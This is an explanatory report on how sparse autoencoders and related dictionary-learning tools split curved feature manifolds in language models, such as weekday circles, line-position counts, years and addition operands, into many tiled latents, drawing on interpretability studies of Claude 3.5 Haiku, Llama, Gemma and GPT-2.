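# How sparse autoencoders fragment feature manifolds into many latents

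## What are sparse autoencoders and feature manifolds?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions and describes each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few of them. This works well when the network stores a property as a direction, but less well when it represents a continuous quantity, such as a year or a position in a line of text, along a curve. The autoencoder then often splits the curve among many units that each respond to a short stretch of it. Viewed individually, these units look like separate concepts, but whether they should be treated that way is an open question.

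### Activations as sums of directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an activation vector, which is a point x in a space of d dimensions. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers most often study a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the vector accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

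Single coordinates of such vectors are often hard to interpret, and directions have proved more informative. Work on word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalised such results into the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction W. If two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, they contribute a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ to the activation. The hypothesis only concerns how the network stores features, and computing one, such as whether a text is in French, may still be very nonlinear.

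A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, so a network that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction can store at most d features. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more than two, at angles that made them interfere slightly. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are only almost perpendicular, is called superposition. When one feature is present, several others then appear faintly present too, which causes little error as long as few features are present at once.

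Superposition also makes the directions hard to find. No rotation of the axes, including the one found by principal component analysis (PCA), can line up with all of them, because there are more directions than axes. Dictionary learning instead uses the sparsity, searching for a large set of directions such that each activation needs only a few. Sparse autoencoders are the form of dictionary learning that researchers have scaled to large language models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4.

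### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, the basic unit of the autoencoder. Each latent has a row of E, which determines how strongly it activates, and a column of D, the fixed direction it adds to the reconstruction. Activations are never negative, so a latent can add its direction but not subtract it. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

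Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. S is a penalty that grows as more latents fire, or as they fire more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given dictionary size and training method, more sparsity usually means a worse reconstruction. No term in the loss refers to French, gender or any other concept.

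The common versions differ in σ and S. The oldest uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. The L1 penalty gives a useful training signal, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. If a single latent with a unit-length decoder column should fire with strength a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2, so activations are too small. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder columns (or weight the penalty by it), since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making anything sparser.

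JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the L0 norm, which counts the active latents, so it penalizes large activations no more than small ones.

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest. This enforces sparsity directly, so the loss is just the squared error. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

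Much of the evidence involves two related models, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) from that layer's input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which reads from and writes to several layers at once, so one latent can represent a property across layers. A crosscoder latent has a separate decoder direction at each layer, but the output at any one layer is still a sum of a few fixed directions.

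### Latents and features

In this report, "latent" means a unit of the autoencoder, and "feature" means a property that the network itself represents. A latent may match a feature, cover part of one, or mix several. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is harmless when the two match. For curved representations, whether they match is the問question under study, so using one word for both would assume the answer. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make the same distinction in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

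A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss even if its latents don't match features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the whole space, but it would reveal no structure. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but their latents can still correspond only loosely to features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that a substantial share of the active latents in late layers closely match individual MLP neurons. The remaining latents varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values, which makes it harder to say what in the network they correspond to.

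### A circle of weekdays

The linear representation hypothesis is usually taken to mean that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) disputed only the first claim. Their best-known counterexample is the days of the week, whose representations they found arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

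An idealised version is easy to write down. Take two perpendicular directions u and v of length one, number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and let θ = 2πk/7. The weekday's contribution to the activation is then

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

Sunday ends up next to Monday, as it should. On a straight line the two would sit at opposite ends.

Engels and colleagues give a test for whether the circle should count as two ordinary features, one along u and one along v. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that do not occur together. The latitude and longitude of place names might pass as independent, and dog breeds with one direction each would be parts that never occur together. A circle meets neither condition. Knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, so the coordinates are far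 from independent, and no choice of axes makes one coordinate zero at more than two points of the circle. It is therefore better to treat the circle as one feature whose value needs two numbers.

The weekday circle is an example of a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which the network represents a continuous variable. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The circle's is one, because the angle is enough. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, which for a circle is two. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe a curve representing the number of characters since the last line break, which has intrinsic dimension one but twists through about six dimensions. They argue that a straight line would make neighbouring counts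 hard to tell apart, while a separate perpendicular direction for every count would take up far too many dimensions.

Seven points, one for each day of the week, are not enough to establish a curve. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suggested looking at what lies between them. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a continuous representation over a set of separate directions. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle does respect a continuous notion of time. In mathematics, however, "manifold" has a strict definition involving smoothness, and no one has established that these structures meet it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use the word throughout *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* but admit that it is partly convention and partly hope. They observe curved,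 low-dimensional structures near which activations appear to lie.

### Strength and the cone

In the same note, Olah mainly argued that the linear representation hypothesis had combined two separate ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the linear behaviour mattered much more. Linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector grows longer. A circle can meet both requirements, so a feature can be both multidimensional and linear.

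The scaling requirement changes the shape of the object, however. A sentence may be about Tuesday or may only mention it in passing, and the weekday's contribution becomes

r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where r ≥ 0 is the strength. Each point of the circle now traces a ray as r varies, and the whole circle contracts to zero as r falls. In general, a curve with varying strength sweeps out a cone with its tip at zero. For a circle centred on zero this cone is flat and fills a disc. If the network also adds a fixed direction for "this is a weekday", scaled by the same r, the circle lifts off and the cone has its familiar shape, now spanning three dimensions. Either way the angle carries the day and the distance from the tip carries the intensity. (Olah allows for a constant offset that moves the tip away from zero.)

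Papers differ on whether a feature's magnitude counts as a dimension. Gurnee and colleagues call a curve one-dimensional even when its strength varies, reasoning that every feature has a magnitude. Bhalla and colleagues give a plain ray dimension one, which amounts to counting the magnitude. The definition of intrinsic dimension above does not count it. How much the magnitude r varies in real networks is uncertain. This matters because the toy autoencoders that Michaud and colleagues trained behaved quite differently on data with and without such variation.

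### Adding the manifolds together

An activation usually carries many features at once. Bhalla and colleagues write it as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where the sum runs over the few features present on that input, mᵢ is a position on the manifold of feature i, and fᵢ maps that position into activation space. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. For the token "Tuesday" in a French news report, a simple version might be

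x = r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v) + a₁W₁ + a₂W₂

with W₁ for French and W₂ for news. Those last two terms are ordinary linear features. Their manifold is a single ray, and the only thing left to specify is the strength. The original hypothesis is therefore the simplest case of the mixture, the one in which every manifold is a ray. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe the same move as one from features that are present or absent to features that can also carry a continuous value, possibly in several dimensions.

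Manifolds can also be in superposition. When their embedding dimensions add up to more than d, their subspaces cannot all be perpendicular, so features interfere as they did in the toy network. Bhalla and colleagues use this equation to state definitions and prove results, without claiming that real networks obey it exactly, and then check how far the results hold in real models.

Sparse autoencoders still have their original design. The interpretability company Goodfire recalls in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that the hope was for each direction to represent a single concept, with the magnitude along it representing something like intensity. One latent is enough for a feature that lies along a ray, but not for the weekday circle, because a latent can only move the reconstruction back and forth along one ray.

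Several latents can represent the circle together, in more than one way. Four latents, pointing along u, −u, v and −v, can rebuild every point exactly with at most two active at a time. The negative directions are necessary because activations cannot be negative. With seven latents, one per day, only one is active on each day and two between days. With 24, each could represent a short arc alone, with a small error. In the terms of Bhalla and colleagues, a dictionary can capture a manifold with a small shared group of latents, tile it with latents that each respond to one region, or end up in a diluted state between the two. In all three cases, each latent is a straight direction.

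## Which latents track position in a text?

The 24-latent weekday dictionary was hypothetical. The best-documented real case of tiling involves a variable with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. Source code, emails and scanned articles often wrap at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict where the lines end. To do this, the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, keep a running count of characters even though tokens aren't labeled with their lengths, subtract the count from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this.

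### Ten latents for 150 counts

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" tests Haiku on varied prose in which the original line breaks are replaced with new ones, each at the last word boundary before a fixed width. The widths are 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability at every width. The paper's dictionary is a crosscoder with 10 million latents rather than a plain autoencoder.

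The first two candidates appeared in an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. They seemed to fire at roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters into a line. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count to get its tuning curve, then looked for smooth curves that varied a lot with the count. They found ten such latents. Their activations rise and fall one after another along the line, usually with two active at once. They resemble place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Later latents cover more characters than earlier ones. Dictionaries of other sizes contain latents with very similar ranges.

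The researchers would probably have missed the pattern if they had only read through examples. They saw dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks, and could not tell them apart until they tested the latents on the artificially wrapped text.

To see what the ten latents were covering, they averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each count and applied PCA to the 150 mean vectors. Six components hold 95% of the variance of these means. In the first three components the means form something like a helix, and in the next three a more complicated twist. (Averaging removes the variation between tokens with the same count, so the 95% describes the means and not individual activations.)

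A linear probe, which is a linear regression from the activation to the count, also predicts the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that the count increases steadily along some direction, but the counts may still lie on a curve. For example, on a helix with points (cos ωt, sin ωt, ct), a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers t exactly, however much the curve turns in the other two.

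The count is also inexact. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes that treat each count as a separate class, which had a root mean squared error of five. They take this as a sign of noise in the representation itself, which would fit the latents' wide ranges.

Ten latents can cover 150 counts because neighbours overlap. When latents i and i + 1 are both active, they contribute

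zᵢdᵢ + zᵢ₊₁dᵢ₊₁

to the reconstruction, where d is a latent's decoder direction. As the line gets longer, zᵢ falls and zᵢ₊₁ rises, and the sum moves gradually from one direction towards the other. The ratio of the two activations therefore locates the count more finely than either range does alone. While only these two are active, the sum stays in the flat plane that their directions span. When latent i drops out and i + 2 comes in, the path bends into a new plane. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, averaged the results at each count, and got a curve close to the real one, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. They compare it to a spline, a smooth curve approximated piece by piece.

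The decoder directions of neighbouring latents are similar, those of latents further apart are partly opposite, and at still greater distances the similarity turns positive again. The mean activations show the same ripple, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduced it by taking 150 vectors arranged around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions while preserving the similarities as well as possible. The distant pairs cannot all be perpendicular in five dimensions, and the leftover similarity appears as ripples. The latents' directions therefore reflect the shape of the curve they cover, which would be left out if the ten latents were described separately.

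### Removing and replacing the count

A curve in averaged activations could be a by-product that the model doesn't use for prediction, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on it. In one experiment, they ablated (set to zero) the top principal components of the averaged activations at a single early layer, and compared this with ablating random subspaces of the same size. Ablating the count subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. This kind of test can mislead if the subspace also carries other features in superposition. They argue that this is less of a concern here because the count is active on so many tokens that sharing its subspace would cause a lot of interference.

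The other experiment replaced one count with another. In the prompt, the last line is 42 characters long so far and the next word should be "aluminum", which does not fit within the 50-character width, so the right continuation is a line break. For each count c, they subtracted the mean activation for the real count and added the mean for c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The intervention covered three adjacent early layers and also changed the count on the preceding token, so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is better evidence than any probe, since it changes the model's behaviour. Both experiments show that the model uses the count, but they act on the whole subspace, so they don't show whether the count's division into ten ranges plays any role of its own.

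### Line width and characters remaining

Another family of latents is active on line-break tokens and responds to the width of the line that just ended. One fires when that line was 40 to 60 characters long. These latents tile the range of widths much as the others tile the range of counts, but the model represents the two quantities in largely separate directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for every value of each quantity. The best-aligned pairs of count and width probes, those where count equals width, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 in the residual stream.

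Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the two quantities to produce a representation of the characters remaining. About a third of the way through the model, latents fire as the line approaches its limit, whatever the next word is. This curve is simpler, with two components holding 92% of the variance for remainders below 40 characters, perhaps because there are fewer values to keep apart. Ablating this plane again has a large effect only before a line break, and substituting a different remainder changes the prediction as expected. Later latents also depend on the length of the predicted next word. Some fire only if the word will not fit and make a line break more likely, while others fire when it just fits and make a break less likely. These latents cover regions of a space with two variables, characters remaining and word length, so describing them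 by position alone would be incomplete.

Haiku has similar families of latents for token length, with overlapping short, medium and long ranges. It also has them for the row and column of a cell in a Markdown table, which is written in plain text with vertical bars between the cells.

### The same count in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Not every model could predict the line breaks well, and size was a poor guide to which ones could. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the breaks, while Pythia-410m, a research model about a quarter of its size, predicted 63.8%. Google's Gemma 2 models reached 71–78%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data explains the difference.

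The models that do well also represent the count more clearly. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.791 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.363 in GPT-2. In Llama, three components explain 97.1% of the variance of the means, so its curve may be simpler than Haiku's, although using a single line width could also account for some of that.

For three of the models, they ranked the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders by how much their mean activation varied with position. Many of the top latents have hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma 2 that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 span almost the full range from 0 to 149 in all three models, though GPT-2's latents are less clean and cluster more towards the ends. Latents therefore tile position in models other than Haiku, and in ordinary sparse autoencoders as well as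 crosscoders. The number 20 was a cut-off, so it isn't comparable with Haiku's ten. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often did not mention position.

Sinii and Balagansky also projected the mean activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents. In Llama and Gemma 2, the projected curve nearly coincides with the original. This is a weaker test than rebuilding the curve from latent activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did, because a projection can combine the latents' directions with any coefficients, including negative ones, while an autoencoder can only use the activations its encoder produces.

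The causal evidence for Llama comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They found a similar helix at layer 5, with three components capturing 96.8% of the variance of the means. Ablating these components sharply increased the error in placing line breaks at every width tested, while ablating a random three-dimensional subspace made little or no difference. Fine-tuning on the task cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but copying only the coordinates of the fine-tuned model's cleaner helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9 at best. Llama seems to need the helix for this task, but most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from changes outside it.

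In Gemma 3 4B, some individual neurons also respond to narrow ranges of line positions. Of the eight layer 20 transcoder latents with clean peaks at particular line positions that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, seven follow the tuning curve of a single MLP neuron. Most of the seven also match their neuron's weights. Since neurons belong to the original network, dictionary training cannot be the only source of these narrow ranges. The same may not be true of Haiku, whose count latents appear in the first two layers, where attention heads build up the count. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare those latents with individual neurons.

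### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Line breaking could be a special case, because it is common in training data and rewards precise counting. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested four other tasks in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The variables were the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the row (0 to 14) and column (0 to 8) of a cell in a Markdown table, and the order of magnitude of a number in ordinary text (0 to 8).

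For each variable, they trained probes and applied PCA to the mean activations at each value. They could study latents only in the Gemma models, since Qwen3 4B had no public autoencoder. Among latents active on more than 5% of tokens, they took the 20 whose mean activation varied most with the variable. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve rose or fell almost throughout. The probe scores and component counts below cover all three models. The latent counts are for the layer with the most selective latents and are given for Gemma 2 2B, then 9B.

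| Variable | Best probe score on test data | Components for 90% of variance | Selective latents in top 20 | Monotonic latents in top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% | 1 | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Table column | 98–100% | 1 | not reported | not reported |
| Indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Magnitude | R² 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

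Bassi and Tomar conclude that a variable has a clean one-dimensional manifold with tiling when the model can compute it from the current token, as they believe it can for bracket depth and table column. Indentation and table row require information from other positions and take up more dimensions. Magnitude, which depends on meaning, has no orderly curve, and its latents have erratic tuning curves.

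The evidence for tiling is weaker than this summary suggests, even for brackets. The mean activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and depth 0 is well apart from them. Merely distinguishing inside from outside brackets would produce much the same pattern, and would also put most of the variance in one component. Bassi and Tomar report latents that peak at specific depths, but of the three tuning curves they plot, one is for a latent that detects depth 0, one rises with depth and one peaks at the maximum. None resembles the middle of Haiku's sequence. The bracket probe also overfits badly, with at least 99% accuracy on its training data. For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly pick out the first value. Four latents in Gemma 2 2B rank highly on several tasks, but all respond mainly to zero, so they probably mark the start of a structure rather than a position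 within it.

The selectivity measure makes tasks difficult to compare. If a latent fires equally at m of a variable's n values and nowhere else, and the mean weights every value equally, its peak is n/m times its mean. Such a latent could pass the threshold while covering up to four of the 15 table rows, but only one of the six indentation levels. The measure also ignores whether a tuning curve is smooth, which is why magnitude, the least orderly variable, has more selective latents than table rows. Magnitude's erratic tuning curves are better evidence of disorder than its lack of monotonic latents, because most latents in a clean tiling would rise and then fall. The 5% cut-off may also have removed the latents that matter most here, those that respond only to a rare value.

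The proposed rule also fits poorly with Haiku. Its character count depends on all the earlier tokens in the line, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, and the curve needs six components, yet this is the clearest tiling anyone has described. Part of the confusion is that the number of components measures embedding dimension, not intrinsic dimension. Every variable in the table has a single coordinate and could lie on a curve of intrinsic dimension one. A variable that needs only one component is closer to a straight line than to Haiku's twisting curve, and there is less reason for an autoencoder to tile a straight line.

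Bassi and Tomar also replaced the top three components of a token's activation with those of a token that had a different value. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had no effect. This confirms where the information is, but replacing the directions that separate the values is bound to lower a probe's accuracy, and they did not test whether the model's own output changes. The lack of a Qwen3 autoencoder is unfortunate, because that model's attention heads rearrange the indentation values far more strongly than Gemma's while keeping them in order, as Haiku's do with character counts.

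### Token position

Earlier work on position latents studied a simpler quantity, a token's place in the context. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) examined an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Before its first layer, GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for each token. The autoencoder reads this sum, so the researchers could compute its response to every combination of token and position. About 50 of its 24,576 latents responded to position, and almost none responded to both position and token. Most of the position latents covered a range of positions, but the first few positions, where the learned position vectors are further apart, each had at least one latent of their own.

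Before the ReLU, the value of a position latent roughly follows a sine wave along the context. The wave rises above zero only once, so the ReLU turns it into a single local bump. Chughtai and Lau also found that position latents do not generalize beyond the 128-token contexts on which the autoencoder was trained. On later tokens, they fired as though the token came much earlier, which contributed to a very large reconstruction error. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because most current models do not add learned position vectors.

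Some position latents cover the whole range of positions instead of a fragment of it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some have decoder directions along which the activation tends to rise or fall with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole context, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.4. The paragraph latents are unaffected by extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they do not simply track distance from the last line break.

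These broad latents are compatible with tiling, and whether a study finds broad or narrow latents depends partly on its measure. A rank correlation is high for latents whose activation steadily rises or falls with position and low for those that peak in the middle of the range, and Sun and colleagues considered only latents that fire often. Variance across positions, which Sinii and Balagansky used, can detect both kinds. Both kinds could even describe the same helix, with one broad latent following the axis along which position increases and many narrow latents covering the turns.

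## Which latents track numbers, years and dates?

The latents that respond to numbers and dates are more varied than the ones that respond to line position. Some respond to a range of neighbouring values, while others respond to a particular digit wherever it occurs. For some variables, such as the orders of magnitude that Bassi and Tomar tested, the tuning is erratic. This variety fits the way numbers are used and written. A year usually has to be exact, while a character count can be off by a few and still be useful. Numbers can also look alike without being close in value. For example, 1987 is next to 1988 on a timeline but shares its last digit with 1977.

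### Circles from clusters of latents

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by searching a dictionary for groups of related latents. They reasoned that if only two latents spanned a circle, both would have to fire at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder would probably spread many latents around the circle instead, and neighbours would have similar decoder directions. They therefore clustered the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they ran the autoencoder on a large set of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and applied PCA to the reconstructions.

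A cluster can contain latents that point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose a dictionary has one latent per weekday, with directions evenly spaced around a flat circle. Adjacent days are 51° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. A method that links only similar pairs still joins Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday.

In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 layer 7 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half by eye. They found clusters that reconstruct the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score that combines their two tests of irreducibility. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks overall intensity.

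Engels and colleagues' layer 8 autoencoder for Mistral 7B has 65,536 latents, which a simpler method grouped into about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found weekdays and months, but no years. On the Mistral circles, "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. If the clusters were just sets of unrelated day and month detectors, there would be no reason for these words to land in the right gaps. Engels and colleagues found no other clearly irreducible clusters in Mistral, and they don't know whether their method missed some or whether there are few to find.

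They also checked that Mistral uses the weekday plane that these latents jointly represent. They gave the model problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation on the weekday token to another day's position on the circle, and held everything outside the plane at its average. They measured the effect as the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the answer that fits the substituted day, so lower values mean a stronger effect. At layer 8 the difference averaged −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations on these problems. When they applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32) but the fitted one did not (0.03).

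The plots reveal little about the individual latents. They show what each cluster reconstructs as a whole, with points coloured by token, and many different divisions of the circle would give the same picture. Weekdays are also a poor test, and variables with more values are more informative. Most of the weekday points sit at the corners of a heptagon, so a latent tuned to a short arc around Tuesday is hard to tell from an ordinary detector for the word "Tuesday".

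### Five variables in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues plotted how individual latents in Llama 3.1 8B respond to templates in which one quantity varies. They recorded the layer 19 residual stream at the last token. The shapes in the table are their descriptions of the latents' activations.

| Variable | Prompt | Number of prompts | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | helix |
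| Weekday | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | circle |
| Temperature | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Age | "They are [number] years old." | 99 | line |
| Colour | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |

They first checked that these shapes affect the model's output. For each variable, they divided the prompts into bins, found the centre of each bin, and moved the activation of a mid-range prompt step by step from one centre to the next. As they moved along the temperature line, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. The test used no latents, so it is evidence for the manifolds but not for any particular way of dividing them.

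They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. This section covers what the most important latents for each manifold respond to, and a later section covers how many latents each manifold needs.

For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the circle, ran them through each autoencoder, and coloured every point by its most active latent. Each day has its own region. In TopK autoencoders, the regions are wedges that fan out from the centre, while in L1 autoencoders they have straight boundaries. The latents are cleanly tuned to days, but the method exaggerates this because colouring by the single most active latent always produces a partition, even when several latents fire at every point.

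For temperature, Goodfire's summary of this work describes a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the range and another for extreme heat that fires at the other end. Goodfire reports that, across the manifolds, latents cover regions of different sizes in different places, but this pair is weak evidence of such tiling. Because a latent's activation cannot be negative, even a straight line through the model's average activation needs two latents, one for each direction. A latent that peaks at mild temperatures and falls off on both sides would be better evidence. The labels also suggest that these latents respond to weather as a topic, in which case they would fire on snow or heatstroke without any number in the text.

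Tuning is less tidy for colours. Their activations form a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. Plotted against hue, the latents show mixed selectivity, meaning that a single latent responds to more than one region or property. This may be partly due to the plot, since a latent that responds to one compact patch of the surface, such as dark reds, could look irregular once the other dimensions are collapsed. Latents also show mixed selectivity for sentence length, which Bhalla and colleagues measured on 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. Sentence length has a single coordinate, so collapsed dimensions can't explain the result there.

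Sentence length and magnitude fit a pattern in which tuning is clean when the text states a value explicitly and untidy when the model has to infer it. Haiku's character count does not fit, because Haiku has to infer the count and its latents are the cleanest known. Clean tuning might instead appear where precise values help the model predict text, as they do before a line break. Very little prediction depends on the exact length of a sentence. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and different ways of choosing latents.

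### Two codes for the year

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most important latents for years in each autoencoder, and the curves are smooth and regular. But in most of the autoencoders, some latents respond to the final digit, so they fire once every ten years across the whole range. Others carry information about the decade. For example, 1987 activates one latent that also fires for 1977 and 1997, and another that also fires for much of the 1980s, so neither latent is enough on its own to identify the year.

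Twenty latents, one for each final digit and one for each decade, can distinguish all 100 years of a century, with two active at a time. Using one latent per year would take 100. Broad overlapping ranges like Haiku's would need fewer, but an error of five, typical for Haiku's character count, would turn 1987 into 1992.

It also means that a fragment need not cover an interval. A final-digit latent activates on years spaced ten apart. A search for latents with a single activation peak would miss it, and someone who read its top examples would probably label it "numbers ending in 7" and not connect it to dates. That label would be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the latent as a complete concept, because the model's representation of the year also depends on the decade.

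Tokenization might also explain the digit latents. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into pieces of at most three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". If the prompt ends with the year, Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the token "7", and a latent that fires every ten years might only be detecting that token. Information about the decade would have to come from the previous token through attention. The tuning curves look the same under either explanation. Prompts that continue for a few words after the year, as the temperature prompts do after the number, would help distinguish the two. GPT-2's year circle doesn't have this problem because its points are tokens for whole years.

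### Exact and approximate sums

Arithmetic gives better evidence that the two codes are real. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which can write to several later layers. They gave Haiku the prompt "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each latent's activation on the equals sign. An operand plot shows a latent's activations on a square grid, with a along one side and b along the other.

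A latent that responds to values of b near 57 has one thick stripe in its plot, while a latent that responds to values of b ending in 9 has ten thin stripes, ten units apart. A latent for the sum has diagonal stripes, because a + b stays constant along a diagonal. It has one broad stripe if it responds to sums near 92, and a series of narrow stripes if it responds to sums ending in 5.

Some latents between those for operands and those for sums work like entries in a lookup table. One fires when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Its plot is a grid of isolated points, and it would fire on 200 of the 10,000 prompts if it responded perfectly. A less exact latent fires when a number near 36 is added to a number near 60, so its plot shows a patch instead of a grid.

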